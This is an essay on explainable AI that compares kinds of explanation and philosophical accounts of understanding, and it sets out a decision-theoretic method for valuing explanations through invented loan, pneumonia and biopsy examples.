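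*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which Wood and Robbins wrote with colleagues, argues that criticisms of one type of system don't always apply to others, even within the military. Similarly, Wood's case against explanations for operators may not extend beyond combat, because it relies on extreme time pressure and dedicated handlers. A doctor with ten minutes to consider a risk score has time to read an explanation, and a hospital with high staff turnover may have nobody who knows the software the way Wood knows Buddy.

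### An output, a model, a fact or a decision

Naming the person does not yet settle the explanandum. Suppose a bank uses this invented formula:

Score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

Income is in tens of thousands of dollars a year, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 4. An applicant who earns $30,000 and has missed one payment scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the bank refuses her. A request to explain what happened could refer to any of these:

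- **The output.** She scored 3 because her income added six points and the missed payment took away three.
- **The model's general behaviour.** For every applicant, one missed payment costs as much as $15,000 of income.
- **A fact in the world.** People who have missed a payment may be more likely to default on a loan, and there may be a reason for it. The formula contains no information about that reason. Someone would have to study borrowers.
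- **The final decision.** The bank refused her because its managers set the bar at 4 and the loan officer chose not to make an exception. With the bar at 3, the same score would have got her the loan.

Technical research focuses on the model and its outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) divides the field into four problems: explaining a whole model, explaining one outcome, inspecting a model's properties, and designing a transparent model from the start. None of the four concerns the borrower's circumstances or the bank's choice of threshold. According to the survey, explanation methods assume that all the features a system uses are known. If a lender's system secretly added data the applicant never supplied, an explanation based only on her application form would be incomplete.

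Operators often want to know about the world, but the explanations they receive are about the model. For example, a doctor wants to know whether a patient with pneumonia is safe at home. "Asthma lowers the risk" accurately described the pneumonia model, but it was a dangerous answer to that question.

### Whether decisions or systems need explanations

Robbins thinks the usual principle, that AI must be explicable, should apply to particular actions rather than to AI itself. When his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself. When she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, he doesn't mind. The harmful act needs an explanation, and it would be silly to conclude from this that children must be explicable in general. In the same way, refusing someone a loan requires an explanation whether a person or a machine does it, but choosing a move in a board game doesn't.

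A blanket rule would therefore prohibit harmless and useful systems. Robbins's examples include software that flags suspicious credit card payments and a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He would judge the second program by its accuracy rather than its reasons. He reports that it detects 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human call handlers, and is 30 seconds faster on average.

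This is a convincing objection to requirements that cover all AI, and it gives whoever writes a requirement the definite task of listing the decisions that need explaining. But Robbins's own examples show how hard it is to tell which decisions are low-risk. He says that the emergency program can't cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest the caller is no worse off than without it. But he concedes in a footnote that call handlers might come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the program finds one. He also says that the detection of cancerous moles needs no explanation, since a positive result simply leads to a biopsy. He doesn't discuss patients whose cancer the algorithm classifies as harmless, and who may not get a biopsy.

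The credit card case works better because the customer can easily check the software's output. When the software flags a payment, the bank asks her whether she made it. She knows the answer, so she can correct a false alarm without knowing how the software works. This has little to do with the size of the stakes, so a requirement could exempt outputs that someone can easily and reliably check by other means, even when a mistake would be serious.

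The need for an explanation may begin with the decision, but once a decision is on the list, that need limits which systems people can use to make it. If a loan officer has to explain a refusal but followed an opaque score, he can't give the real reasons. He could offer others that sound good, but Robbins rightly distinguishes a decision that happens to be justified from one that someone made for good reasons. In his example, an algorithm labels a man a dangerous criminal because of his race. The man may be dangerous, but a judge who learned the reason for the label should still reject it.

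### Recognising a bad reason

Robbins's other, more radical argument is that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. For such a decision, a human must be able to check that the algorithm's reasons are acceptable, and so must already know which reasons are acceptable. But then, he argues, programmers could write those reasons into an ordinary rule-based program, and machine learning would be unnecessary.

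He illustrates this with a model that refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A human can reject this explanation, but only because she already knows that these are bad reasons for a loan decision and that a low ratio of debt to savings, for example, is a good one. So the bank could have programmed the good reasons into the system from the beginning.

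The argument fails because it assumes that people who can recognise bad reasons must also know all the good ones. Most people can see that height is irrelevant to a loan without being able to list everything that is relevant. The doctors on the pneumonia project recognised that something was wrong with the asthma rule, although they could not have written down a complete formula for the risk of death, which is why a model was needed.

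A complete list of good reasons would not be enough to write the program, because the list doesn't include the weights. Everyone at the bank might agree that only income and missed payments should count. With the formula above, the applicant scores 3 and the bank refuses her. If the bank used the same two considerations but changed the formula to 3 × income − 2 × missed payments, she would score 9 − 2 = 7 and the bank would approve her. Machine learning can estimate from past loans which weights predict repayment better, and a person can still inspect the result if the model is simple enough. Robbins's argument may be a reason to prefer interpretable models, but it doesn't make learning from data unnecessary.

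Because weights matter, the check that Robbins has in mind also has a gap. Asthma is an acceptable factor to consider when a patient has pneumonia. A reviewer who only compared the model's reasons with a list of approved ones would have missed the mistake, because the model had the direction of asthma's effect wrong.

The part of the argument that still holds concerns reasons that are unfamiliar to the operator. Robbins imagines a diagnostic algorithm that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor couldn't tell at once whether this was nonsense or a discovery. Researchers could test whether the colour is associated with the disease, and if it is, doctors and ordinary programs could use it from then on. But that might take years, and the doctor has to decide about a patient today. Explanations can help operators reject reasons they already know to be bad. A requirement that relies on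 operators to vet reasons should also specify what to do when a reason is new to them, such as ignoring the output or asking a specialist.

### Two true answers about one loan

Even if everyone agrees that the one output to explain is the applicant's score of 3, there is more than one correct way to explain it.

Feature attribution needs a point of comparison. If the average applicant earns $40,000 and has no missed payments, the average applicant's score is 8, and our applicant's is five points lower. Her income accounts for 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 of the difference, and her missed payment for −3. According to this explanation, the missed payment lowered her score more than her income did.

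The counterfactual explanation is that an extra $5,000 of income would have got her the loan, because 2 × 3.5 − 3 = 4. A clean payment record would also have been enough, but she can't undo a missed payment. The useful advice is therefore about her income, which ranked second in the attribution.

Both explanations are true of the formula. The attribution explains why she scored lower than the average applicant, and the counterfactual shows what would have changed the result. If the bank gives her only the attribution, she may spend her time regretting the missed payment without realizing that a modest pay rise would have been enough.

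The choice of comparison can even change whether a factor counts for or against her. If we compare her with someone who only just qualified, on $50,000 with two missed payments (10 − 6 = 4), her income now contributes −4 and her payment record +3, because she missed fewer payments. Her payment record has gone from her biggest weakness to a strength, although neither she nor the formula has changed. A requirement only to "provide feature attributions" leaves the choice of comparison to the vendor.

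Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, give a general description of what goes wrong when people get the wrong type of explanation. They write a person's uncertainty as ω = (x, y, φ), where x is the input, y is the output and φ is the gap in the person's understanding, including why they want to fill it. Of all the available techniques E, only some, E*(ω), would resolve that uncertainty. The selection problem occurs when the chosen technique ê is not one of them:

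ê ∉ E*(ω)

For the applicant, x is her income and payment record, y is the score that led to the refusal, and φ is her wish to know what she could change. E*(ω) contains the counterfactual but not the attribution. If she wanted to know why other people scored higher, the reverse would be true, even though x and y would be the same.

Vlases and Morrison argue that this mismatch is built into the way most systems work. People have questions in ordinary language, but the software offers either a menu of explanation techniques they may not understand or a single technique picked in advance by a developer who may not know what they want to ask. They propose using a language model to read the question and choose the technique, and they sketch a version for medical imaging with four techniques.

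The formal statement makes the problem precise but doesn't show how common it is. That depends on how often people choose badly, which Vlases and Morrison leave to future studies, along with a comparison between their tool and a plain menu. Another difficulty is that an applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" could be seeking either explanation. Vlases and Morrison acknowledge that a question may not fully express what a person wants to know, and suggest that the system could ask about the person's goal before answering.

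Choosing among the available techniques more carefully can't help if none of them provides the information the user needs. The loan officer wants to know whether the score is wrong about this applicant. The missed payment may have been the bank's own mistake, or she may have started a better-paid job last week. The attribution and the counterfactual both correctly describe what the formula does with the figures it received, but he can't learn from either that a figure is false. An explanation might prompt him to check the payment record, but so might a screen that displayed her income and missed payments next to the score.

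## Deciding what counts as understanding

A requirement can specify who needs an explanation and what question it should answer, yet leave open how well that person has to understand the answer. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque model to score patients with pneumonia, and a triage nurse sees the three factors that did most to raise each score. For one patient, they are a fast heart rate, old age and low blood oxygen. The nurse can repeat this list, but she has no idea whether the model will score the next patient higher or lower. The requirement doesn't settle whether she understands the first patient's score.

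The answer depends partly on whether the list must accurately describe the model, and partly on whether she must be able to do more with it than repeat it.

### Whether an explanation has to be true

Philosophers of science have traditionally treated explanation as factive, meaning that both the explanation and the thing it explains must be true. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) points out that without this requirement, discarded theories such as phlogiston would count as genuine explanations. Páez discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a man believes that vandals burned down his house when the real cause was faulty wiring. The man has a story about the fire, but he doesn't understand why his house burned down.

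Páez concludes that nobody can explain an opaque model's decisions in this traditional sense. Even someone with the training data and every weight (the strength of a connection inside a neural network) can't trace a particular mistake to a particular path through the network. He adds that training involves randomness. He therefore wants the field to aim for understanding instead, which he thinks people can reach through partly false accounts.

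Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, disagree. They apply four standard philosophical accounts of explanation to a system that grades breast density in mammograms, and argue that all four fit. On one account, an explanation is a valid deduction from facts and at least one law or law-like statement. To explain why the system graded an image as dense, one could list the numbers that encode the image, the weights in all 18 layers, and the rule that the system picks the most probable grade, then derive the grade by arithmetic. On another account, the training procedure and data explain why the system is so accurate (in the clinic, it agreed with experts on 90% of cases). Of the remaining two accounts, one requires causes and the other requires parts and their activities. A network's nodes and signals can serve as either.

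Their main argument is that a complex explanation is still an explanation. If a steel ball rolls towards a magnet, we can explain this by saying that magnets attract iron and steel, or we can add the friction, the distance and the laws of force. The longer version is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. For a network with millions of weights, the deduction is just very long. This seems right, and randomness in training doesn't undermine it, since a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input.

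Erasmus and colleagues don't claim that the nurse could understand such a deduction. In their view, understanding requires an explanation plus something that depends on the person. They argue that opaque models lack interpretation, which they define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The nurse's list is an attempt at this. An interpretation can cover the whole model or a single output, and it may only approximate the original explanation.

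The disagreement with Páez is largely about the word "explanation", but in a rule the meaning of that word affects which systems comply. If a rule says only that a system must be "explainable", every neural network complies on Erasmus and colleagues' reading, and a vendor could just hand over a file of weights. On the traditional reading, as Páez applies it, no opaque model could comply, and whoever wrote the rule probably wanted neither result.

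### Explanations that are close enough to the truth

If the nurse's list comes from a post-hoc method such as LIME, it is probably only approximately true. LIME's weighted sum is a different calculation from the model's and sometimes gives a different result. Some critics conclude that such explanations are rationalisations and give people only "ersatz understanding". In reply, Fleisher (2022) points out in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that scientists learn from models that are false in the same two ways.

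Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods in a model idealisations. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they never interacted, and a model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher describes three benefits of idealisations. They make a model simple enough to use. They can show that something makes little difference, as molecular interactions do when the gas law is roughly accurate. They can also remove real influences that would hide the pattern of interest, such as the element of chance in bats' sexual reproduction. He argues that LIME's simplifications have the same benefits. When LIME greys out everything in a photograph except a cat's face, it treats the rest as having no influence. That may be strictly false, but it correctly shows the viewer that the rest hardly mattered.

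An invented example shows when this works. Suppose that a heart rate of x beats per minute adds the following number of points to the hospital's risk score:

points = (x − 70)² / 100

A risk model gives a patient with a heart rate of 110 a score of 16 points. A simplified explanation could be "each extra beat adds 0.8 points", which is about right near 110. For a patient at 115, the explanation gives 20 points and the model gives 20.25. But for a patient at 40, the explanation gives −40 points and the model gives 9, because in this model a very slow heart rate also raises the risk. A nurse who took the explanation as a general rule would expect a patient at 40 to score lower than one at 70, but the model gives the patient at 40 9 points and the patient at 70 none.

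The same explanation is therefore accurate enough for one patient and dangerously wrong for another, so Páez wants simplified models to come with a full account of their limits. Scientists know when the gas law breaks down, but a nurse who sees three factors on a screen has no comparable warning. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) also accepts that science has never required strict truth, and tries to distinguish idealisations from deceptive explanations.

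Fleisher only claims that post-hoc explanations can give understanding in principle. He concedes that different methods often disagree about which features mattered most, that people can manipulate some methods, and that successful uses may currently be fairly rare. A hospital would still need to test whether its own tool is faithful enough for the patients it sees.

His position is also closer to the factive one than it seems. In the heart-rate example, the nurse correctly learns that around 110 a faster heart rate raises the score. The straight line makes this easy to state, but she learns nothing from its errors at 40. Some defenders of factivity, whom Páez calls moderate, require only the central claims to be true. A requirement could likewise allow approximate effect sizes, as long as the listed factors really influenced the score in the direction shown.

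### Knowing the factors without being able to use them

Even if the nurse's list is true, Páez would probably deny that she understands the score. He imagines a man whose only knowledge of global warming is that greenhouse gases largely cause it. The man knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand why, because he can't answer what-if questions, such as what would happen if all human activity stopped or a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Páez thinks that answering such questions about an AI system takes some grasp of how the model works, because trying out a few different inputs gives only a weak basis for generalising.

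Fleisher is more lenient. He counts people as understanding if they accept an explanation and can use its information about causes, and he treats understanding as a matter of degree. If the nurse can say that this patient would have scored lower with a slightly slower heart, she has some understanding. If she can only repeat the explanation, she doesn't meet his condition, though he leaves open that she might understand in some other way.

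Nyrup and Robinson (2022) argue in *Explanatory pragmatism* that what counts as understanding depends on its purpose. They regard explaining as an act of communication, and understanding as the ability to draw the inferences that a given purpose requires. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw those inferences. In their example, Mo says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there. His knowledge hasn't changed, but now the purpose is to repair the fridge.

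By this standard, the nurse understands the score well enough to tell the patient's family which measurements raised it, but not to estimate the next score. Whether she can catch a mistake depends on what else she knows. If the patient used an inhaler a few minutes before she took his pulse, and she knows that this kind of inhaler speeds up the heart, seeing "fast heart rate" on the list may be enough to make her suspect the score is too high.

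Understanding a model can depend on background knowledge even when the model is very simple. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from activity in one group of camera pixels. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule means nothing to a traffic controller. If they show the turn-off onto a road that leads to the junction, she can see why the rule works and when roadworks might make it fail. If they show a car park in another part of the city, she knows what the pixels show but not why activity there helps predict jams.

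Almost anything could count as a good explanation under this approach, given a suitable purpose. Nyrup and Robinson accept this. If a coma patient's relatives believe in astrology and the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story, the position of the stars could be a good explanation of the system's prediction. They reply that coherence is rarely the only purpose, and that astrology fails when accuracy matters too. This may be a good defence of the definition, but a requirement has to state the purpose, or a vendor can pick one that is easy to meet.

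Nyrup and Robinson's case study is a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. Its developers called it interpretable and hoped this would reassure physicians and scientists. Nyrup and Robinson find it plausible that the model is highly explainable to researchers, because it is a simple sum of nine inputs that match clinical details and features of brain activity researchers already study. Being explainable to researchers doesn't show that a doctor can use the model to decide whether to continue life support.

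Vlases and Morrison's 2026 formula also accounts for the purpose. But even if a tool always picked the right kind of explanation, the nurse might be unable to use the explanation, so her understanding would still need a separate test.

### Six abilities to test

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to describe understanding through what people can do. They identify six groups of abilities, which would look roughly like this in the hospital:

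- **Recognising.** The nurse knows that the number on the screen is a risk score and that higher means worse.
- **Assessing.** She can tell when a score is unreasonable, or too likely to be.
- **Predicting.** She can look at a new patient's measurements and say roughly what the model will output.
- **Intervening.** She can work backwards from a result to the change that would produce it. A developer might do this by altering the model.
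- **Explaining.** She can describe what produced the score.
- **Designing.** She could specify the parts of such a system and how they work together. Hardly any operator needs this.

The later abilities are usually more demanding, but the order isn't strict. Someone who knows how a model works may explain a score without knowing enough medicine to judge it. The nurse can recognise a score but can't predict one. Reciting three factors wouldn't count as explaining, because Speith and colleagues exclude parroting. They suggest detecting parroting by asking people to rephrase an explanation or predict outcomes in altered cases.

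What people can do doesn't always match what they understand. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, note that an engineer who is given the fix for a bug may be able to repair it without understanding it. Conversely, someone might understand a system but lack the words to explain it. Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, but defend using them because researchers can measure them. That reason is good enough for a hospital, which needs its staff to be able to do certain things and doesn't need to settle what understanding is. The engineer's case still shows why it is useful to test people on new problems, since she might fix this bug but be unable to fix the next one.

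The philosopher Henk de Regt has a similar view. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, he thinks understanding depends on context and a person's skills, not on truth or the feeling of something clicking.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The feeling of understanding something is a poor guide to actual understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil tested how well people could explain everyday objects and found that participants systematically overestimated their own understanding, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

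Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read AI explanations. They ran one study with 40 participants and a moderator, and another with 107 crowd workers and no moderator. Participants used a spreadsheet-like interface that showed feature attributions from a method called SHAP for one output at a time, and had to work out the model's general behaviour from these. When the researchers examined their understanding, participants felt they understood the model less well than they had before.

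The heart-rate example shows how such an illusion could arise. Someone who has seen the explanations for three patients with fast hearts will probably conclude that a faster heart always means more points. Each explanation is accurate, and the person feels they understand the model until they are asked about a patient with a heart rate of 40.

The study is good evidence that people initially rate their understanding too highly, but weaker evidence about how much they understood, because questions may lower people's confidence just by being difficult. The participants were also not professionals using a system in their own field. A nurse's knowledge that a very slow heart is dangerous might help her do better, or it might only make her more confident.

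Even so, asking operators whether they understand a system is a bad way to find out if they do. Bohlender and Köhl reject self-reported understanding as a standard, as do Speith and colleagues. Their position counts against the many user studies that only ask participants whether an explanation is clear. If being examined lowers people's confidence, a short test during training might make staff more careful, although somebody would have to check that the effect lasts.

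### Choosing a standard that people can test

The table applies each view to the nurse who can recite the three factors but can't predict the next score.

| View | Does she understand the score? | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional factive view | No, if the list is false. Even a true list may not be enough | Comparing the list with the model's behaviour |
| Páez | No, if she can't answer what-if questions | What-if questions about the model |
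| Fleisher | To some degree, if she can use the list to say what would have changed this score | The same kind of question, but he sets no pass mark |
| Nyrup and Robinson | Yes for telling the family what raised it, no for estimating the next one | The inferences that a stated purpose requires |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Open: the score has an explanation whether or not she understands it | A separate measure of what she finds understandable |
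| Speith and colleagues | She can recognise it but not predict the next one, and may be able to assess it | A task for each ability |

Most of these verdicts are compatible, because factivity concerns how an explanation relates to a model, while the abilities belong to a person. They conflict over a second nurse, who has used the model for years and predicts its scores almost perfectly, but thinks it responds to how breathless patients are when it actually uses their heart rate. On the factive view she doesn't understand why patients get the scores they do, though by Speith and colleagues' standard she has an important kind of understanding. Her predictions will be good as long as breathless patients also have fast hearts, but will fail for a breathless patient whose medication slows the heart. A hospital therefore has reason to want both a true explanation and staff who can use it.

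The philosopher Maya Krishnan would skip the question of what counts as understanding and check directly whether a system achieves aims such as fairness. Speith and colleagues reply that the same abilities serve many aims, and that a separate account of understanding clarifies what explanations contribute to each. For instance, if a hospital's error rate fell after it introduced explanations of AI outputs, the cause might be better understanding or staff spending longer on each patient.

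Abilities are the easiest standard to measure, but the test must be designed carefully. If the model gives 90% of patients a low score, a nurse who always predicts "low" will be right 90% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of high and low scores, she would be right only 50% of the time.

The choice of ability matters even more, because predicting a model's output is different from knowing when it is wrong. A doctor could have predicted perfectly that the old pneumonia model would score asthma patients as low-risk, and still have sent them home because she trusted it. The nurse who knew about the inhaler could catch a mistake without being able to predict the next score. The argument that operators must understand AI outputs is about catching errors, so the relevant ability is assessing. To test it, the hospital would have to show the nurse a mix of correct and incorrect scores and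 see whether she can tell them apart.

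## Stating what the explanation should achieve

A hospital that tests whether a nurse can tell correct scores from incorrect ones has already decided that the explanation should help her catch errors. Another hospital might want explanations so that patients accept the software, or so that researchers learn something about pneumonia.

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treats explanation methods as instruments for achieving such ends. He thinks the right instrument depends on the topic (what someone wants explained), the stakeholder (who wants it explained) and the goal (why they want it). The goal has to be named along with the topic and the stakeholder, because one person can have several goals. According to Buchholz, counterfactual explanations suit a person who wants to contest a decision, but not one who wants recourse, meaning a way to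 get a better result next time.

In Miller's invented example of a screening tool, the counterfactual about chess and women's engineering groups gives the rejected computer scientist strong grounds for a complaint, but it is bad career advice.

Even a sensible counterfactual can fail as a guide to recourse, because it describes different inputs but not how the person could bring them about. The loan applicant who scored 3 needed an extra $5,000 of income to reach the bank's threshold of 4. Suppose she can earn it only by buying a car on credit to get to a better job, and she then misses a car payment. Her new score is 2 × 3.5 − 3 × 2 = 1, below her original 3.

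An explanation may also have a goal beyond the stated one. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge separates the proximate aim of an explanation, such as making a model's workings clear, from its ultimate aim. He cites a conference poll about cancer surgery, in which people chose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot that had a 2% risk but would not answer questions. All but one chose the human. If explanations persuaded such patients to choose the robot, 13 fewer in every 100 would die, even though the explanations would not have helped anyone catch an error.

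In the operator argument, the immediate aim is for the nurse to understand the score, and the ultimate aim is for her to make fewer mistakes with patients. If a requirement states only the immediate aim, a vendor can meet it without reducing those mistakes.

### Describing the goal as a decision

"Fewer mistakes" is still a vague goal, because some mistakes are worse than others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) proposes stating the goal as a decision and valuing an explanation by how much it improves that decision. A later version (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML.

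One of their examples is a physician who must decide whether to order an invasive biopsy. To describe her task, a researcher has to specify five things:

- **Actions (a).** She orders a biopsy or doesn't.
- **States (s).** The disease is present or absent, and she doesn't know which.
- **Utility, u(a, s).** This is a number for how good each action is in each state.
- **Signals.** Before she decides, she sees the patient's features x (such as age and test results), the model's prediction ŷ and the explanation z.
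- **Probabilities.** These describe how often each combination of signals and state occurs.

The numbers in this example are invented. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not doing one is worth 0.5 either way. The expected value of a biopsy therefore equals the patient's risk of disease, so the physician should order one only if the risk is above 50%. Half of her patients have a 70% risk and half have a 10% risk.

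If she knew nothing about individual patients, she would have to treat them all alike. Their average risk is 40%, so a biopsy for everyone is worth 0.4 per patient, and a biopsy for nobody is worth 0.5. The best she can do is 0.5. In general,

R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

where E is the average over all patients and maxₐ means choosing the action with the highest average.

If she can tell the two groups apart, she should order biopsies for the high-risk patients only. That is worth 0.7 on average in the high-risk group and 0.5 in the other, so her overall average is 0.6. The formula is now

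R_X = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x] ]

because she chooses the best action for each set of features x before averaging over patients. Nobody who has only these features to go on can do better than R_X on average.

### Three values of explanation

Hullman and colleagues use these quantities to define three values. The **theoretic value** is the most that information about individual cases could add:

theoretic value = R_X − R₀ = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

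Researchers can calculate this ceiling before they recruit anyone for a study. If it is close to zero, the task is unsuitable for testing explanations, because even perfect use of the patient's data would hardly improve the decision. Hullman stresses in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the ceiling depends on the task, not on the explanation method. Replacing LIME with a different feature attribution method can't raise it.

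A real physician will usually fall short of the ceiling. Suppose that, without an explanation, she orders biopsies for 60% of the high-risk patients and none of the others. She gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62 in the high-risk group and 0.5 in the other group, for an average of 0.56.

The **human-complementary value** is what the patient's features could add to the information already contained in her decisions:

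human-complementary value = R_{H,X} − R_H = 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04

Here H is the physician's own decision, and R_H is the best that an ideal reasoner could do after seeing that decision and nothing else. If the physician ordered a biopsy, the patient must be in the high-risk group, so the ideal reasoner would order one too. The patients she left alone have an average risk of about 27%, so the ideal reasoner would also leave them alone. The result is 0.56, exactly what the physician achieved. (This assumes that the high-risk patients she misses are no more or less likely to be ill than the ones she catches.)

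The **behavioural value** is the difference an explanation actually makes to people's decisions, and only an experiment can measure it:

behavioural value = B_with − B_without

B_with is people's average utility with the explanation, and B_without is their average utility without it. If the explanation leads the physician to order biopsies for 80% of the high-risk patients, her average utility is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66 in that group and 0.58 overall, so the explanation's behavioural value is 0.58 − 0.56 = 0.02. Among 1,000 patients, this means 100 more biopsies, of which 70 find the disease and 30 don't.

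A gain of 0.02 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is half of the 0.04 that was available. Without the other two values, a researcher couldn't tell whether the gain was small because the explanation was weak or because the task left little room for improvement.

The behavioural value can also be negative. A more dramatic explanation might lead the physician to order biopsies for 80% of the high-risk patients but also for 40% of the low-risk ones. Her average in the low-risk group then falls to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. Her overall average falls by 0.06 to 0.50, which is no better than someone would do without looking at any patient.

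The gain from an explanation can even exceed the theoretic value. A physician who used to order a biopsy for everyone would get 0.4. If an explanation helped her sort the patients perfectly, she would gain 0.2, twice the theoretic value, because she started below R₀.

### Choosing the utilities

All of these figures depend on the utilities, which reasonable people can disagree about. In one version of the biopsy example, Hullman and colleagues assign a utility of −100 to an unnecessary biopsy, −10 to no biopsy and 0 to a necessary biopsy. The physician should then order a biopsy only if the risk is above 90%. Neither of the groups above has a risk that high, so she would treat every patient the same way whether or not she could tell the groups apart, and the theoretic value would be zero. The same software could be useful in one hospital and useless in another with identical patients, because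 the second hospital considers biopsies more harmful.

Hullman and colleagues point out that doctors weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. Where the utilities are uncertain, they suggest calculating the theoretic value for every possible threshold and reporting the lowest result. This test is very demanding, and in the biopsy example the lowest result is zero because a physician with a threshold above 70% or below 10% has no use for the distinction between the groups. A hospital would learn more by asking its physicians which thresholds they consider reasonable and checking only those.

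Participants in a study also need to know the utilities. Hullman complains that researchers often give people one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. If a researcher asks the physician to find every case of the disease, the physician might sensibly order a biopsy for everyone. That decision is worth only 0.4 by the hospital's utilities, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the explanation had confused the physician.

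### Why an ideal reasoner would not need the explanation

Hullman and colleagues' Proposition 1 looks at first like bad news for explanations. It concerns methods that compute an explanation from the inputs and the prediction, as most feature attribution methods do. Such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both:

R_{X,Ŷ,Z} = R_{X,Ŷ}

The reasoning has four steps:

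1. The explanation is a fixed function of the prediction and the inputs, z = ℰ(ŷ, x). The same patient with the same prediction always gets the same explanation.
2. The ideal reasoner knows x, ŷ and how the method works, so she can work out z before anyone shows it to her.
3. Seeing z therefore doesn't change her estimate of the risk: p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ).
4. If her estimate is the same, so is the best action, and her expected utility doesn't change either.

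LIME complicates the first step because it tests randomly chosen copies of an input, so its results can differ between runs. The conclusion still holds, since the random choice doesn't depend on whether the patient is ill.

An ideal reasoner who has the inputs doesn't need the prediction either, because the model computes it from those inputs. So the proposition counts against explanations only in the sense that it also counts against AI models altogether. Real people can't work out everything that follows from a patient's data. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues, a deterministic calculation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. The number 8,633 already determines its two prime factors, but most people would still find it useful to be told they are 89 and 97.

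An explanation of this kind can therefore help only by correcting something that people do imperfectly. Hullman and colleagues describe two such imperfections. A "misinformed" physician perceives the evidence unclearly and mistakes some high-risk patients for low-risk ones. An explanation might draw her attention to a blood test she overlooked. A "misoptimizing" physician estimates the risk correctly but doesn't always act on it, perhaps because she is in a hurry. She might benefit from an explanation that helps her judge whether the model's prediction is right.

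Researchers can tell these two apart by asking the physician for her risk estimate as well as her decision. If she says 70% and orders no biopsy, the problem is how she acts on her estimate. Hullman recommends scoring the estimates with a rule under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe.

Someone who knows nothing about the disease or about how often the model is right can get neither kind of help, because she has nothing to compare a list of factors with. A feature attribution might therefore help an experienced physician catch an error, but there is little reason to expect it to help a novice. A novice would need information about the patient's condition itself, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as part of explainable AI.

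### When an explanation adds new information

Proposition 1 doesn't apply to operators who can't see the inputs. Suppose the physician's screen shows only "high risk", and the model relies on lab results that she never opens. Half of the high-risk patients have one abnormal result and a 95% risk, and the other half have a different one and a 45% risk. If she can't tell them apart, she should order biopsies for all of them, which is worth 0.7 on average. If an explanation names the abnormal result, she can spare the patients with the 45% risk and raise the average to (0.95 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.725. The hospital could achieve the same thing by putting the lab result on her screen.

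Operators may also have information that the model lacks. The triage nurse who saw a patient use an inhaler knows something that isn't in x, so R_X is no longer the limit of what she can achieve. Hullman and colleagues try to allow for this in the human-complementary value, on the assumption that people's predictions eventually reveal everything they know. But a yes-or-no decision can't reveal that much. The nurse might think of the inhaler only when she reads "fast heart rate" in the explanation, and a ceiling based on her earlier decisions would leave this out.

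Auditing is different because the auditor is uncertain about the model, not about a patient. Two models might give the same answer to the same question even though only one learned from toxic comments. An auditor who saw only the question and the answer couldn't tell which model had produced it, but one who could look inside the model might. An explanation drawn from the model's internal activity is not a function of the input and output alone, so the first step of the proof fails.

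A deeper limit, which the pneumonia model illustrates, is that the framework's probabilities come from recorded data. If a researcher took the recorded deaths as the true states, a physician who sent asthma patients home would score well, because the asthma patients in the records had received aggressive care. An explanation that made her suspicious enough to admit them would have negative behavioural value, even though it might save their lives. Hullman and colleagues accept that past data are a poor guide for some decisions.

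### X-rays, fake reviews and a toxic model

Hullman and colleagues studied a simple task, estimating house prices. They calculated how much an ideal reasoner gains from knowing a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material. The gain was 24.2%, measured in average percentage error, but only 9% if the reasoner already had a person's price estimate. So people's own estimates already contained much of the information an explanation could help them extract.

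The medical demonstration used chest X-rays, and the decision was again whether to order a biopsy. The disease was heart dysfunction, which the researchers identified from two blood tests. The theoretic value was about 0.12 on a scale where a necessary biopsy earns 1, so there was some room for explanations to help. But the "human" decisions came from a rule, not from physicians. The researchers applied the rule to eight kinds of finding in radiology reports, such as an enlarged heart. The demonstration shows that researchers can calculate the first two values from existing hospital data, but it does not show that explanations help doctors read X-rays.

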